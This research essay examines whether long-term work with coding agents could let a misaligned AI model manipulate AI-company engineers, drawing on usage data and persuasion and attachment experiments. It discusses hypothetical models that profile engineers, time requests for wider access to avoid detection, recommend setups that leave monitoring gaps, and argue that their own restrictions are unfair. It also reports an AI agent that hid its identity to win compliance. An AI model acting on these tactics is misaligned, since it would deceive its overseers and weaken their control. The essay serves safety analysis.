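By default, Claude Code needs the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people eventually stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, a security newsletter, gives the approval rate as 93%. That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, since most of the requests were presumably harmless and a careful reader would have approved them too. But people who approve requests this often soon start doing it by reflex.

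Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows what people do as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the tool run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well: users with around ten sessions stopped Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work that follows one instruction.)

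Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of method. New users check each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it is the best evidence that experience teaches people where to look. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more skeptical and reported that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Experienced users still let more than nine turns in ten run without interruption.

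The reasons users interrupt Claude are more informative than how often they do it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Other users stopped Claude because they had what they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. Suspicion of Claude's motives was not among the common reasons. These users were supervising the quality of the work, so an attempt at manipulation that accompanied good work would not have prompted most of their interruptions.

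Anthropic also looked at why Claude stops on its own. In 35% of cases, it stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, and in 12%, it stopped to request missing credentials, tokens or access. Both are useful, but Claude has some influence over the user's choice when it lists the options. Requests for access, which would seem alarming in a staged test of manipulation, are an ordinary part of the engineer's week.

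Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This fall isn't directly comparable with the apparently opposite trend among customers, because the customer figure compares new users with experienced ones, turn by turn, while the staff figure covers a whole company over five months in which the models improved. Staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct, but they could also have stopped looking for errors. The number of interventions would fall in either case. To find out which happened, a company would have to plant known errors and record how many its staff caught.

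### What the model learns about the engineer

In a short test, the model gets a few facts about the participant from a questionnaire. A model that has worked with an engineer for months may have access to memories of earlier sessions, the engineer's notes and code comments, and the team's shared files. Dassanayake and colleagues expect that a misaligned model could use this history to profile the engineer and tailor its approach to his motives and biases.

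Ordinary coding sessions reveal things about people that they didn't set out to share. In its study of expertise, Anthropic used a model to infer each user's occupation from clues such as file names, vocabulary and the project notes that the agent loads at the start. The model could infer an occupation in about 70% of sessions. It also rated the user's expertise at the task based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. A manipulator would want to know which subjects a person can't check, and who corrects whom is close to that information.

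It is less clear whether this knowledge would make the model more persuasive. In *Levers*, personal information added only 0.4 points. Six months of shared work might add much more, or the effect might be small because arguments that suit one person suit most people. Knowing that an engineer is weak on networking also differs from knowing what his opponents could say to change his mind. The first would help a model deceive him about a network setting, but might not make an appeal to his conscience more persuasive.

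The developer also learns about the model. He finds out how it phrases things when it is guessing, and he may notice if its manner changes around a particular topic. His company can also search the stored conversations afterwards, whereas a human colleague who won his trust over lunch would leave no such record.

### Many attempts, and a choice of moment

A model that works with a developer for months can wait for a good moment to make its case, while a model in a persuasion test must make its case immediately to whichever participant it gets. *When AI builds itself* describes a harmless incident that shows what such a moment might look like. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. In about two hours, Claude found the faulty setting and confirmed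 a fix, which would normally have taken two or three days. If Claude had asked for wider access during those two hours, an engineer would probably have granted it with few questions.

It is tempting to conclude that a model with thousands of chances must eventually succeed. That ignores the risk that an attempt exposes it. Suppose each attempt has one chance in 1,000 of working and one in 100 of leading the engineer to report it, and that a report ends the campaign. The probability that the model succeeds before anyone reports it is then

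0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 9%

no matter how many months it has. If the model waits for moments when an attempt has one chance in 100 of working, and the risk of a report stays the same, the figure rises to 50%. So patience may matter more than the number of attempts.

The numbers are invented, and the second one is the hardest to defend. An engineer who would report a bribe is unlikely to report a request for a password that the agent plausibly needs. If he refuses, the model loses nothing and can ask again next week. Having many chances to catch the model therefore protects mainly against attempts that are easy to recognize.

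A model might also be unable to carry out such a plan. An agent that starts each session afresh doesn't remember that it was waiting for something. It would need to keep notes where a later session would find them, or arrive at the same plan independently each time.

### Dependence

One Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and they realise they have "no idea what I've been up to anymore". In an OpenAI survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. When a separate question asked how much of the team's computing power they would give up instead, the median answer was 30%.

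If an engineer in this position refuses a permission that the agent needs to proceed, he may have to do the work himself, in code he didn't write. His understanding of that code may also come from the model, since an earlier Anthropic staff survey found that learning about the codebase was one of the two most common uses of Claude. He would then be using what the model had taught him to judge the model's request.

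Dependence on a model may also leave developers with fewer colleagues to ask for a second opinion. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that traffic fell on an internal channel where OpenAI researchers used to ask each other for help, and that one team closed its staffed support sessions. At Anthropic, one employee said that small favours between colleagues once created "a little debt, a little mutual awareness", and that each favour Claude does instead is a lost chance to work with a person. Being able to ask colleagues protects developers only if they still do so.

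However, developers can need a model without doing what it suggests. People still make most of the planning decisions, and they may depend on coding agents in general without caring which one they use. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said of one new model that people were prepared to switch when they saw something that worked better. An engineer with access to three rival models can easily refuse one of them. But staff at an AI company mostly use their own company's model, and an unreleased model may have no substitute of the same quality.

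Skill doesn't disappear at once, either. In Anthropic's data on customers, when a session ran into trouble, experts brought it to a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. The agent also took about twelve actions per instruction from experts and five per instruction from novices, so the people best able to catch a problem let the agent do the most between checks. Whether expertise helps people resist persuasion is a separate question.

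### Why trust and checking come apart

Surveys show widespread distrust of AI output among developers, nearly the opposite of what we would expect if months of use simply made them more trusting. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of about 49,000 developers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, but 46% distrusted the accuracy of the output and only 33% trusted it. A year earlier, more had trusted it than distrusted it. In a survey published in January 2026 by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking software, 96% of more than 1,100 developers did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's shared history). Sonar has a commercial interest in showing a gap between distrust and checking, and "fully" sets a high bar, but the pattern fits the approval data.

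Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model separates trust, which is a willingness to take a risk, from the act of taking it. Whether someone takes the risk depends on how much they trust the other party and how dangerous the situation seems. An engineer may seem to trust an agent more when he turns off approvals, even if he thinks no better of it than he did in spring and turned them off because it now works in a sealed-off copy of the system where mistakes are easy to undo.

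Time pressure can also reduce review without any change in trust. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If he spent the same hours on review, each line would get an eighth of the attention, however suspicious he was. Conversely, a developer who trusts the agent completely may still read every change because company policy requires it.

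People are also bad at reporting their own habits. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic's survey was about productivity and research automation, but a question such as "how carefully do you check?" seems at least as hard to answer accurately, and staff at a company that worries about AI safety would know which answer was expected.

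A staff survey showing healthy scepticism would therefore be weak support for a safety case. The engineer's approvals matter more than his opinion of the agent, and they are already logged.

### Experienced users and the people who left

Some of the difference between new and experienced users in Anthropic's logs may come from who keeps using the tool, because the comparison doesn't follow a fixed group of people over time. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always let the agent run without approval and the other 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 find the tool tedious and quit, 20 of the remaining 50 users let the agent run. The rate has then risen from 20% to 40%, even though nobody has come to trust the agent more.

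The real figures probably reflect some of each. Anthropic's chart, published on 18 February 2026, covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so a user had to start about five sessions a day to reach 750. Such users were probably unusual from the start. Their later sessions also tended to involve newer models than their first ones, and Anthropic notes that they may have taken on harder tasks, which would require more interruptions. Since manual approval is the default for everyone, part of the rise may just be people discovering the option.

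Selection could also hide a loss of trust. If users who suffer a bad failure leave, those who remain will look confident because it never happened to them. This matters when applying the results to AI company staff, who can't easily stop using their workplace's main tool. Their caution may show up in the data because they stay when a customer would leave, or constant use may wear it down. Finding out would require following the same employees from their first week and recording which model they were using at each point.

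### Whom is the relationship with?

That last detail complicates the idea of a months-long relationship with a model, because few models last that long. Google released four versions of Gemini, named Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, within a few months in 2026. Anthropic's chart of how well Claude did in its employees' sessions covers five models, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.7, and the company has released others since. An engineer who says he has worked with Claude for a year has worked with a series of models under one name. Their manner may be much the same, and stored memories and project notes may carry over from one model to the next.

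Replacing the model mostly lowers the risk of a slow campaign, which needs a consistent aim from month to month. A new model may not share the old one's aim, and if it is aligned, it might report what it finds in the notes. The campaign could continue only if training had given both models similar goals, or if the new model took it up after reading the notes.

A change of model may be bad for the engineer. His trust can carry over to a new model with the same name, although the old model earned it. The old model's record is reasonable evidence of the new one's ability, since companies seldom replace a model with a less capable one, but it is weak evidence of the new model's goals, which different training may have changed. His knowledge of where the old model went wrong is also partly out of date, so he could end up trusting the new model like a familiar one without knowing its faults. A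 cautious engineer would start checking more closely again after each change of model.

Anthropic's data hint at which of these happens. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches for which Claude Code worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, with no jump when a more capable model was released. Anthropic takes this as a sign that capability was not the only cause, and suggests that heavy users were building trust in the tool. If so, their trust was in the product and lasted through changes of model. This is far from proof, because the measure covers only about one turn in a thousand and the mix of users was changing.

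A model's age may be a poor guide to how long the working relationship has lasted. A new model may inherit months of memory and a set of permissions, and work with an engineer who stopped reading its predecessor's requests months earlier.

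## Do opinions move further when exposure lasts for weeks?

A model that works with an engineer for months has many chances to influence them, but the effects may not add up. The best evidence for this is a field experiment in which people used a chatbot for eight weeks. The experiment is also the strongest support for the view that short tests overstate how much AI influences people.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

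Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that the researchers had built to argue covertly against each person's existing view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

Covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average. If it were 30 points on a 0-to-100 scale, the effects would be about 1 and 11 points. On a question with two possible answers, the effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

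The third group makes it much harder to attribute the small effect to unusually stubborn participants or to a policy on which hardly anyone changes their mind. The open conversation also came after weeks of ordinary use, so people who were used to a chatbot could still be persuaded by one. That familiarity may have made them somewhat harder or easier to persuade, but the experiment didn't test this because no group had the open conversation without the weeks of use.

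The true covert effect could easily be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, the estimate would have a margin of error of roughly 0.09 standard deviations either way, or less if the analysis adjusted for people's earlier views. The estimate is therefore compatible with a true effect of 0.1 but not with one of 0.3.

The comparison probably overstates the open conversation's advantage a little. If the researchers measured its effect soon afterwards, that effect had little time to fade, whereas the effects of covert arguments from the first weeks had up to two months to fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, about two-fifths of the effect of one conversation remained after a month. The same fading would reduce the open conversation's effect from 0.36 to about 0.14, still four times the covert effect.

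### How often did the topic come up?

The covert chatbot could argue only with people who got onto the subject of the policy. Someone who used it for recipes and job applications may have received no argument at all, but would still count towards the group's average. The average effect is therefore

average effect = share of people who received covert arguments × average effect on those people

The small average effect could mean that the covert arguments were weak or that few people in the group received them. If everyone received one, the average effect was 0.034 standard deviations. If half did, the effect on that half was 0.068. If only one person in ten did, the effect on those people was 0.34, almost as large as the effect of the open conversation on the third group.

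Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla lean towards the explanation that openly persuasive conversations are rare, stressing that a chatbot cannot force its users into one. Which explanation is right hardly matters for elections, because a technique that works only on people who happen to raise the subject won't sway an electorate.

The engineer has less to fear from months of covert arguments if they are weak even when people hear them. But if they were merely rare in the test, we can infer little about him from the result, because permissions and access come up in his work all the time.

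The experiment also changed two things at once, since the open conversation was both undisguised and guaranteed to happen, while the covert arguments might never come up. No group had an open conversation every week, so the study doesn't show whether the effects of repeated persuasion build up. It does show that eight weeks of ordinary use changed opinions less than one conversation arranged by a researcher, even when the chatbot was set up to argue.

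### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message, and can then accept or reject it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applied this distinction to AI. Short tests measure only the second step, because the researcher makes sure everyone in the treatment group receives the message.

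To see how hard it is to get people to start a conversation with a chatbot, researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk to one. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages. In a survey experiment by the same team, one conversation had raised support for a policy on college tuition by about 13 percentage points at first and by about 5 points after five weeks. If the conversations that began with an advertisement were equally persuasive, fewer than four of the 8,253 people would still have held a changed opinion five weeks later.

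Forced attention may also inflate the second step. People in a survey experiment have to look at the material and know that they should concentrate on it. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in such an experiment would remain if it ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. These were guesses about videos, so they are a poor guide to how much to discount the effect of a conversation. However, Chen and colleagues noticed that paid survey participants engaged more willingly with the chatbot than people who arrived through the advertisements.

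People also seem to avoid persuasion when they expect it. According to *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in the US and the UK felt that AI outreach threatened their freedom more when it aimed to persuade them. People in the UK were also less willing to take part in such outreach. The drop in willingness was similar in the US but could have been due to chance.

Chatbots have become better at persuading the people who talk to them. The 2025 experiments found them about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than the advertisements. Both results are compatible with chatbots having little influence on voters, because people may not want to talk to them about politics. Chen and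 colleagues expected chatbots to become more persuasive over time as users came to trust them.

### Four weeks of required conversation

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) removed the problem of reach by having people return to the same topic every week. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with one of four models about one of three topics (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation). Each participant kept the same model and topic throughout.

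Participants began each session by writing at least 50 words, and the conversation then ran for ten turns. Hidden instructions told the model to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments, keep its replies to about 100 words and never let the participant change the subject. The website also showed participants ready-made challenges to the model, such as asking whether it was sure. Afterwards, participants rated how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. They also said how they would split an imaginary €100 between themselves and a relevant charity.

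Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* that participants' convictions mostly stayed where they started. Participants who were highly convinced in the first week rarely became much less convinced, and ratings typically moved by about 10 points out of 100 from week to week. Participants' own reports of opinion change varied more.

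This fits the view that people's opinions are hard to change, but it is weaker evidence than the eight-week experiment. Talk2AI had no group that skipped the conversations, so nobody knows how much convictions would have changed without them. The models were also instructed to criticise arguments, which is different from persuading people to adopt a particular position. The 100-word limit may also have made them less persuasive, since in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when its messages were shorter and slower.

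The question about conviction may also have missed some changes of mind. Suppose a participant gave up her view in the second week and wrote down the opposite view at the start of the third. If she then took "your initial arguments" to mean the ones she had just written, she could truthfully rate herself 100% convinced.

Only 29% of the 2,644 people who registered are in the final data, mostly because the rest didn't complete all four sessions. Those who stayed may have been easier to persuade than average, if people who disliked having a machine contradict them left early, or harder to persuade, if people who changed their minds lost interest.

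The differences between participants are more useful for a safety case. Trust in AI models was the strongest predictor of how much participants said a conversation had changed their opinion. Measured traits and features of the conversation explained about 17% of the variation in those answers, and adding other stable differences between individuals raised this to 55%. A small average effect could therefore hide a few people whom the model influences strongly, and even one such person may be enough to matter for a safety case. But people who trust AI may just be more willing to say that it influenced them.

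Influence can also weaken with repetition. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people followed a deceptive model less and less over a series of questions, while their compliance with a truthful one held steady. People who had already resisted the deceptive model once were especially unlikely to follow it later. This supports the hope that long contact exposes a model that deceives often, but long contact offers little protection against a model that waits and deceives only once.

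### Is AI persuasion missing from the world?

Tadepalli looked for signs of AI models' influence in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and on social media, and found almost none. If models can out-argue champion debaters and anyone can use them, their influence ought to be visible somewhere by now. The argument rests on several kinds of evidence of varying quality.

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of that spending, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence about the effect of conversations with AI, because advertisements are not conversations and an election result has too many causes for anyone to detect an effect of a point or two in either direction.

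Some campaigns used chatbots to canvass voters by text, and one reported that only 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied. Of those, 10–20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, several times longer than a typical short persuasion test. The figures don't measure whether those voters changed their minds.

Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. The five operations also failed to find an audience. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts. Finally, Tadepalli offers as evidence that he has never noticed a bot account persuading anyone, but successful covert persuasion would be hard to notice.

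The argument also has a gap, because the chatbot that most people use made little attempt to persuade them. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), from Princeton University, reports an audit in which people in five states with close Senate races asked ChatGPT questions through their own accounts. Before the election, it named a better candidate in 2 of 576 answers to people who wanted voting advice. A week after the election, when people asked whom they should have voted for, it did so in 34 of 616. If a system almost never recommends a candidate, the absence of an effect on votes doesn't show how persuasive it could be.

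Better evidence that AI can persuade people outside a survey comes from Reddit. Gülen (2025), in *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI’s quiet power to persuade*, describes how researchers posted AI-written comments in the community r/ChangeMyView without telling users that AI wrote them. These comments changed minds more often than comments by people. However, users go to that community to have their views challenged, so the comments already had their attention.

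These cases mostly support Simon's view that persuasiveness is the "easy" part and attention the difficult one. They support Tadepalli's broader conclusion less well because, in nearly all of them, the AI either had no audience or wasn't arguing for anything. They therefore provide little evidence about people who listen to a model that is trying to persuade them.

### What carries over to an engineer

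An engineer who works with agents has to pay attention to them as an ordinary part of his job, much as participants in a survey experiment must pay attention and voters usually don't. The usage data from Claude Code are good evidence of this, since people spend much of the working week with the tool and it sometimes stops to ask them for credentials or access. The engineer can refuse such a request, but he can't easily avoid receiving it. The explanation that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla give for their result therefore mostly doesn't apply to him.

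The developer does not necessarily receive more persuasion. Most of what an agent writes is code or a report on code, and a request for a password usually comes without an argument. It is reasonable to infer that his dose would be higher than that of the people in the eight-week experiment, but nobody has measured it.

Engineers also ask the model what to do, and they may have no view yet when they ask, unlike the people in the eight-week study, whose chatbot argued against a view they already held. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of correct choices by almost 30 percentage points. It was just as influential when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in the outcome.

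Covert advice can work the same way. The Media Online's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* (2026) describes its authors' experiment, in which 179 people did everyday tasks with one of three chatbots, including one that slipped in undisclosed advertisements. Someone who asked for a diet plan might get a recommendation for a particular calorie-counting app. The advertisements influenced people's choices, and most participants didn't realise that the chatbot was manipulating them.

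These experiments are good evidence that a model can steer people who ask it about a choice they don't care much about or don't understand well. They are less direct evidence about engineers, who know more about server settings than most people know about index funds and can often test a recommendation before relying on it. An engineer probably has firm views on whether an agent should be able to reach the model's weights, and a covert campaign against those views might do as little as the one in the eight-week experiment. But he may have no view on which of two ways to set up a logging system is better. If one of them leaves a gap in what the company can monitor, the model could introduce that gap just by recommending that setup.

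The strongest reason to expect covert influence to stay weak is that it has to go unnoticed. People would notice a model that argued as hard as the openly persuasive chatbots do, and their suspicion would make it less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. A short warning that the model was biased against the participant's party made it 28% less persuasive, and people who saw the warning pushed back more. But most of the effect remained, and in the fund experiment a disclosed conflict of interest made no difference. Suspicion seems to protect people only partly, and perhaps mainly when they see the model as a political opponent.

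An engineer who becomes suspicious can report the model, and his colleagues can search its logs. A misaligned model might therefore have to be more cautious than a chatbot in an experiment, which faces neither risk. This too is an inference. The eight-week experiment did not vary how boldly the chatbot argued, so it can't show how strong covert influence could become before people noticed.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* makes the opposing case, that a powerful AI could influence a person, their close allies and most of the information they see, and that the person might be unable to avoid this even if they tried. Some of this already happens at AI companies, where agents write code, other agents review it, and staff ask a model questions they used to ask each other. The essay also argues that the problem might remain even if AIs chose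 not to collude, because they might not be in a position to catch each other's lies. It reports no experiment, and the eight-week experiment can't settle the matter because its participants had one rigged chatbot and could still learn about the policy from everyone else they knew.

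## Do attachment and trust grow over weeks, and do people then comply?

An engineer who has grown fond of a model could do it a favour without changing any of his opinions about access controls. The eight-week experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla measured opinions, so it can't show whether this happens. People would have to grow attached to a model over weeks, and that attachment would have to make them do more of what it asks. There is now a fair amount of research on attachment, but much less on compliance, which means doing what the AI asks whether or not one agrees with it.

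### A month with a warm or a cold model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports the largest trial, which researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran in spring 2025. In one part, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate part, 1,506 others had a single session and a follow-up survey about a month later.

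Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a model acted as if it wanted a relationship with the user. They used Llama 3.1, a freely available model from Meta, and added a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers, to its internal calculations as it wrote. Adding the vector made the model joke, describe feelings, claim to have had experiences and express interest in the person, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five settings, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with the unaltered model at 0. They also randomly assigned whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model could see summaries of their earlier conversations.

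The main measure of attachment was separation distress. At the end of each week, people rated how sad they felt that the conversations were over, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings rose by about 1.9 points a week across all settings, and slightly faster with warmer models. Over the whole month, ratings were 6 points higher with warm models than with cold ones.

Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model for good. The trend is therefore hard to interpret, because people may answer more strongly about an ending when it is final, even if they are no more attached than the week before. An engineer who will still have the model next week is more like a participant in the first three weeks.

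The researchers also measured attachment through behavior. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the model. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took unpaid time, and 44% did it. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% of the single-session group also said goodbye. Many of the goodbyes in both groups were probably politeness, since hardly anyone can have formed a bond in one session. On average, warm models got no more goodbyes than cold ones, partly because the coldest models got a surprising number.

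Other results are evidence against a steadily deepening bond. In the first conversation, people found warm models 11 points more engaging than cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm models and slowly come to like the cold ones. People's sense that the model understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with warm models. People clearly noticed the model's memory of earlier conversations, but it mostly had no effect, except to move them about 3 points towards seeing the model as a friend instead of a tool.

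About 23% of participants came to want the model more over the month while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between wanting and liking, a pattern familiar from research on addiction. Some people would show the pattern by chance, since the researchers classified people only by whether each trend went up or down. But about one more person in every 11 showed it with warm models that discussed personal matters than with cold models that discussed policy. If the pattern is real, a developer who says he is bored with a model may still be reluctant to lose it.

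A model does not have to be extremely warm to have these effects. Attachment peaked at the moderately warm setting of +0.5, and the warmest models put people off. The researchers also scored 100 commercial models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model scored about +0.28.

### Beliefs about AI consciousness

Dassanayake and colleagues describe a scenario in which a model convinces an employee that its welfare matters and that its restrictions are unfair to it. Kirk and colleagues have the best evidence on whether weeks of conversation would make this easier. After a month, people who had used warm models scored 4.93 points higher than people who had used cold ones on questions about whether AI is really conscious, has emotions or feels pain. Among people who had only one session, the gap was 0.88 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

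The researchers asked these questions only once, at the end of the month, so 4.93 points is the difference in people's belief with warm and cold models, not a rise over the month. Part of that difference could come from cold models making people more doubtful.

It is also uncertain how much of the difference between the four-week and single-session groups is due to repetition. Participants came from the same pool but were not randomly assigned to the groups, and people willing to talk to an AI on 20 weekdays may differ from people who sign up for one session and a survey. The timing differed too, because the four-week group answered right after their last conversation and the single-session group answered about a month after theirs. If one warm conversation raised the belief by five points and the effect wore off within a month, the results would look much the same.

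The average effect is modest even on the most generous reading. Most participants still thought that AI was not conscious, though a few may have become convinced that it was.

### What grows with time, and what does not

*Tailored to you* ran for less time but had more intensive sessions. For five consecutive days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a model for advice about their relationships. One group's model had summaries of the earlier sessions, another's had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and the third's had neither. People felt closer to the model with each session, and rated it as more competent and more useful. None of these increases was steeper for people whose model had the summaries or the profile.

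By the end of the week, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. In the groups without the questionnaire profile, participants had also become less comfortable asking people. This matters for the engineer because a colleague's second opinion is one of his main protections. But the advice in the trial was about personal relationships, which can be more embarrassing to ask a person about than a server setting.

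The trials have not shown that a few weeks of conversation reliably make people feel more understood by a model, because their results conflict. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them discussed personal topics every other day with a model that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them, while a fourth group used no AI. The feeling of being understood rose slightly with the agreeable and neutral models, even though neither remembered earlier conversations. In Kirk's trial, that feeling fell. The two trials used different models, topics and questions, and Kirk's participants talked to the model somewhat more often. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

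Some impressions form quickly. In Kirk's trial, warm models moved people 14 points towards seeing the model as a friend, one of the largest effects in the study. That gap was present at the end of the first week and did not grow afterwards, so a week-long test would have detected the full effect.

Two other trials looked mainly at loneliness and dependence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used it for longer each day ended up more emotionally dependent on it. But they chose how long to use it, so dependence may have caused the heavier use. The study also had no comparison group without AI.

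In the trial, the link between time spent and dependence was stronger among people who had to discuss impersonal topics, such as how history shaped technology, than among people who could talk about anything. Technical conversation may therefore create dependence too. But dependence was close to the bottom of the scale when the researchers first measured it, after a week. The average participant also used ChatGPT for only about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user for 28 minutes, while Claude Code users average 20 hours a week, so the trial can't show what happens at the engineer's level of use.

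In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people spent ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or, as a control, playing word games. Replika had no overall effect on their social health. People who saw it as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more, but this is a correlation between two self-reports from the same people.

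Attachment may also carry over from one AI to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people who already had AI companions chat with a generic bot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their view of the bot began to resemble their view of their own companion. An engineer's trust in one model might likewise carry over to its successor, but the finding may not apply to most engineers, who don't have AI companions.

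### A week with an AI posing as a human

The best-known evidence that a relationship leads to compliance comes from research on fraud. In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal builds an emotional bond with the victim over weeks of messages and then steers them into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI could carry out the trust-building stage.

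The researchers told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online, and that they would spend a week chatting with two people on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person with six hours of training in the scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and instructed to deny being an AI. Its software added typing errors and delays, split long replies into several messages, summarised each day's chat and restarted the conversation after long silences. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

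Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. The AI persuaded 46% of them to install its app, and the human partners persuaded 18%. Participants also trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages, and one called talking to it "almost addictive".

With 22 people, those percentages stand for about ten installations for the AI and four for the human. The usual margin of error puts the AI's true success rate anywhere from about 27% to 65%. Everybody received both requests, so the comparison depends on the people who agreed to only one. If the four who agreed to the human's request all agreed to the AI's too, six people agreed to only one request, and all six chose the AI's. A fair coin would give a split that lopsided about 3% of the time. If none of the four agreed to the AI's request, the split was ten to four, and a coin would give one at least that lopsided about 18% of the time.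 The AI probably was more successful, but the size of the gap is too uncertain to rely on.

The two requests also differed, since the human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, each with its own pretext. Some participants may just have found a productivity app more useful. The human partners were chatting as part of their ordinary work, and may have tried less hard than a scammer whose employer threatens him. Gressel and colleagues accept that their human partners were probably less effective than real scammers.

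We can learn only a limited amount about developers from the scam experiment, because it hid the AI's identity and developers know they are talking to a model. A participant who installed the app thought she was doing it for a new friend. Kleinert, Heinrichs and Schiller (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI had this advantage only when participants believed it was human. The AI in the scam experiment would therefore probably have been less successful if people had known what it was. Engineers, by contrast, trust a model because of its work, and the scam experiment did not test that kind of trust.

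The experiment also can't show that time caused the compliance. Both partners had a week, and neither asked a comparison group to install the app on the first day. Perhaps 46% would have installed it after an hour. The researchers measured trust in the two partners only at the end, so the data don't show whether it grew. The experiment does show that an AI could keep up a false identity for a week with fairly well-educated people and get some of them to do what it asked, which is enough to raise worries about fraud.

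### People also comply after one conversation

People can follow a model's advice without first building a relationship with it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK residents talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed these topics said they had followed its advice.

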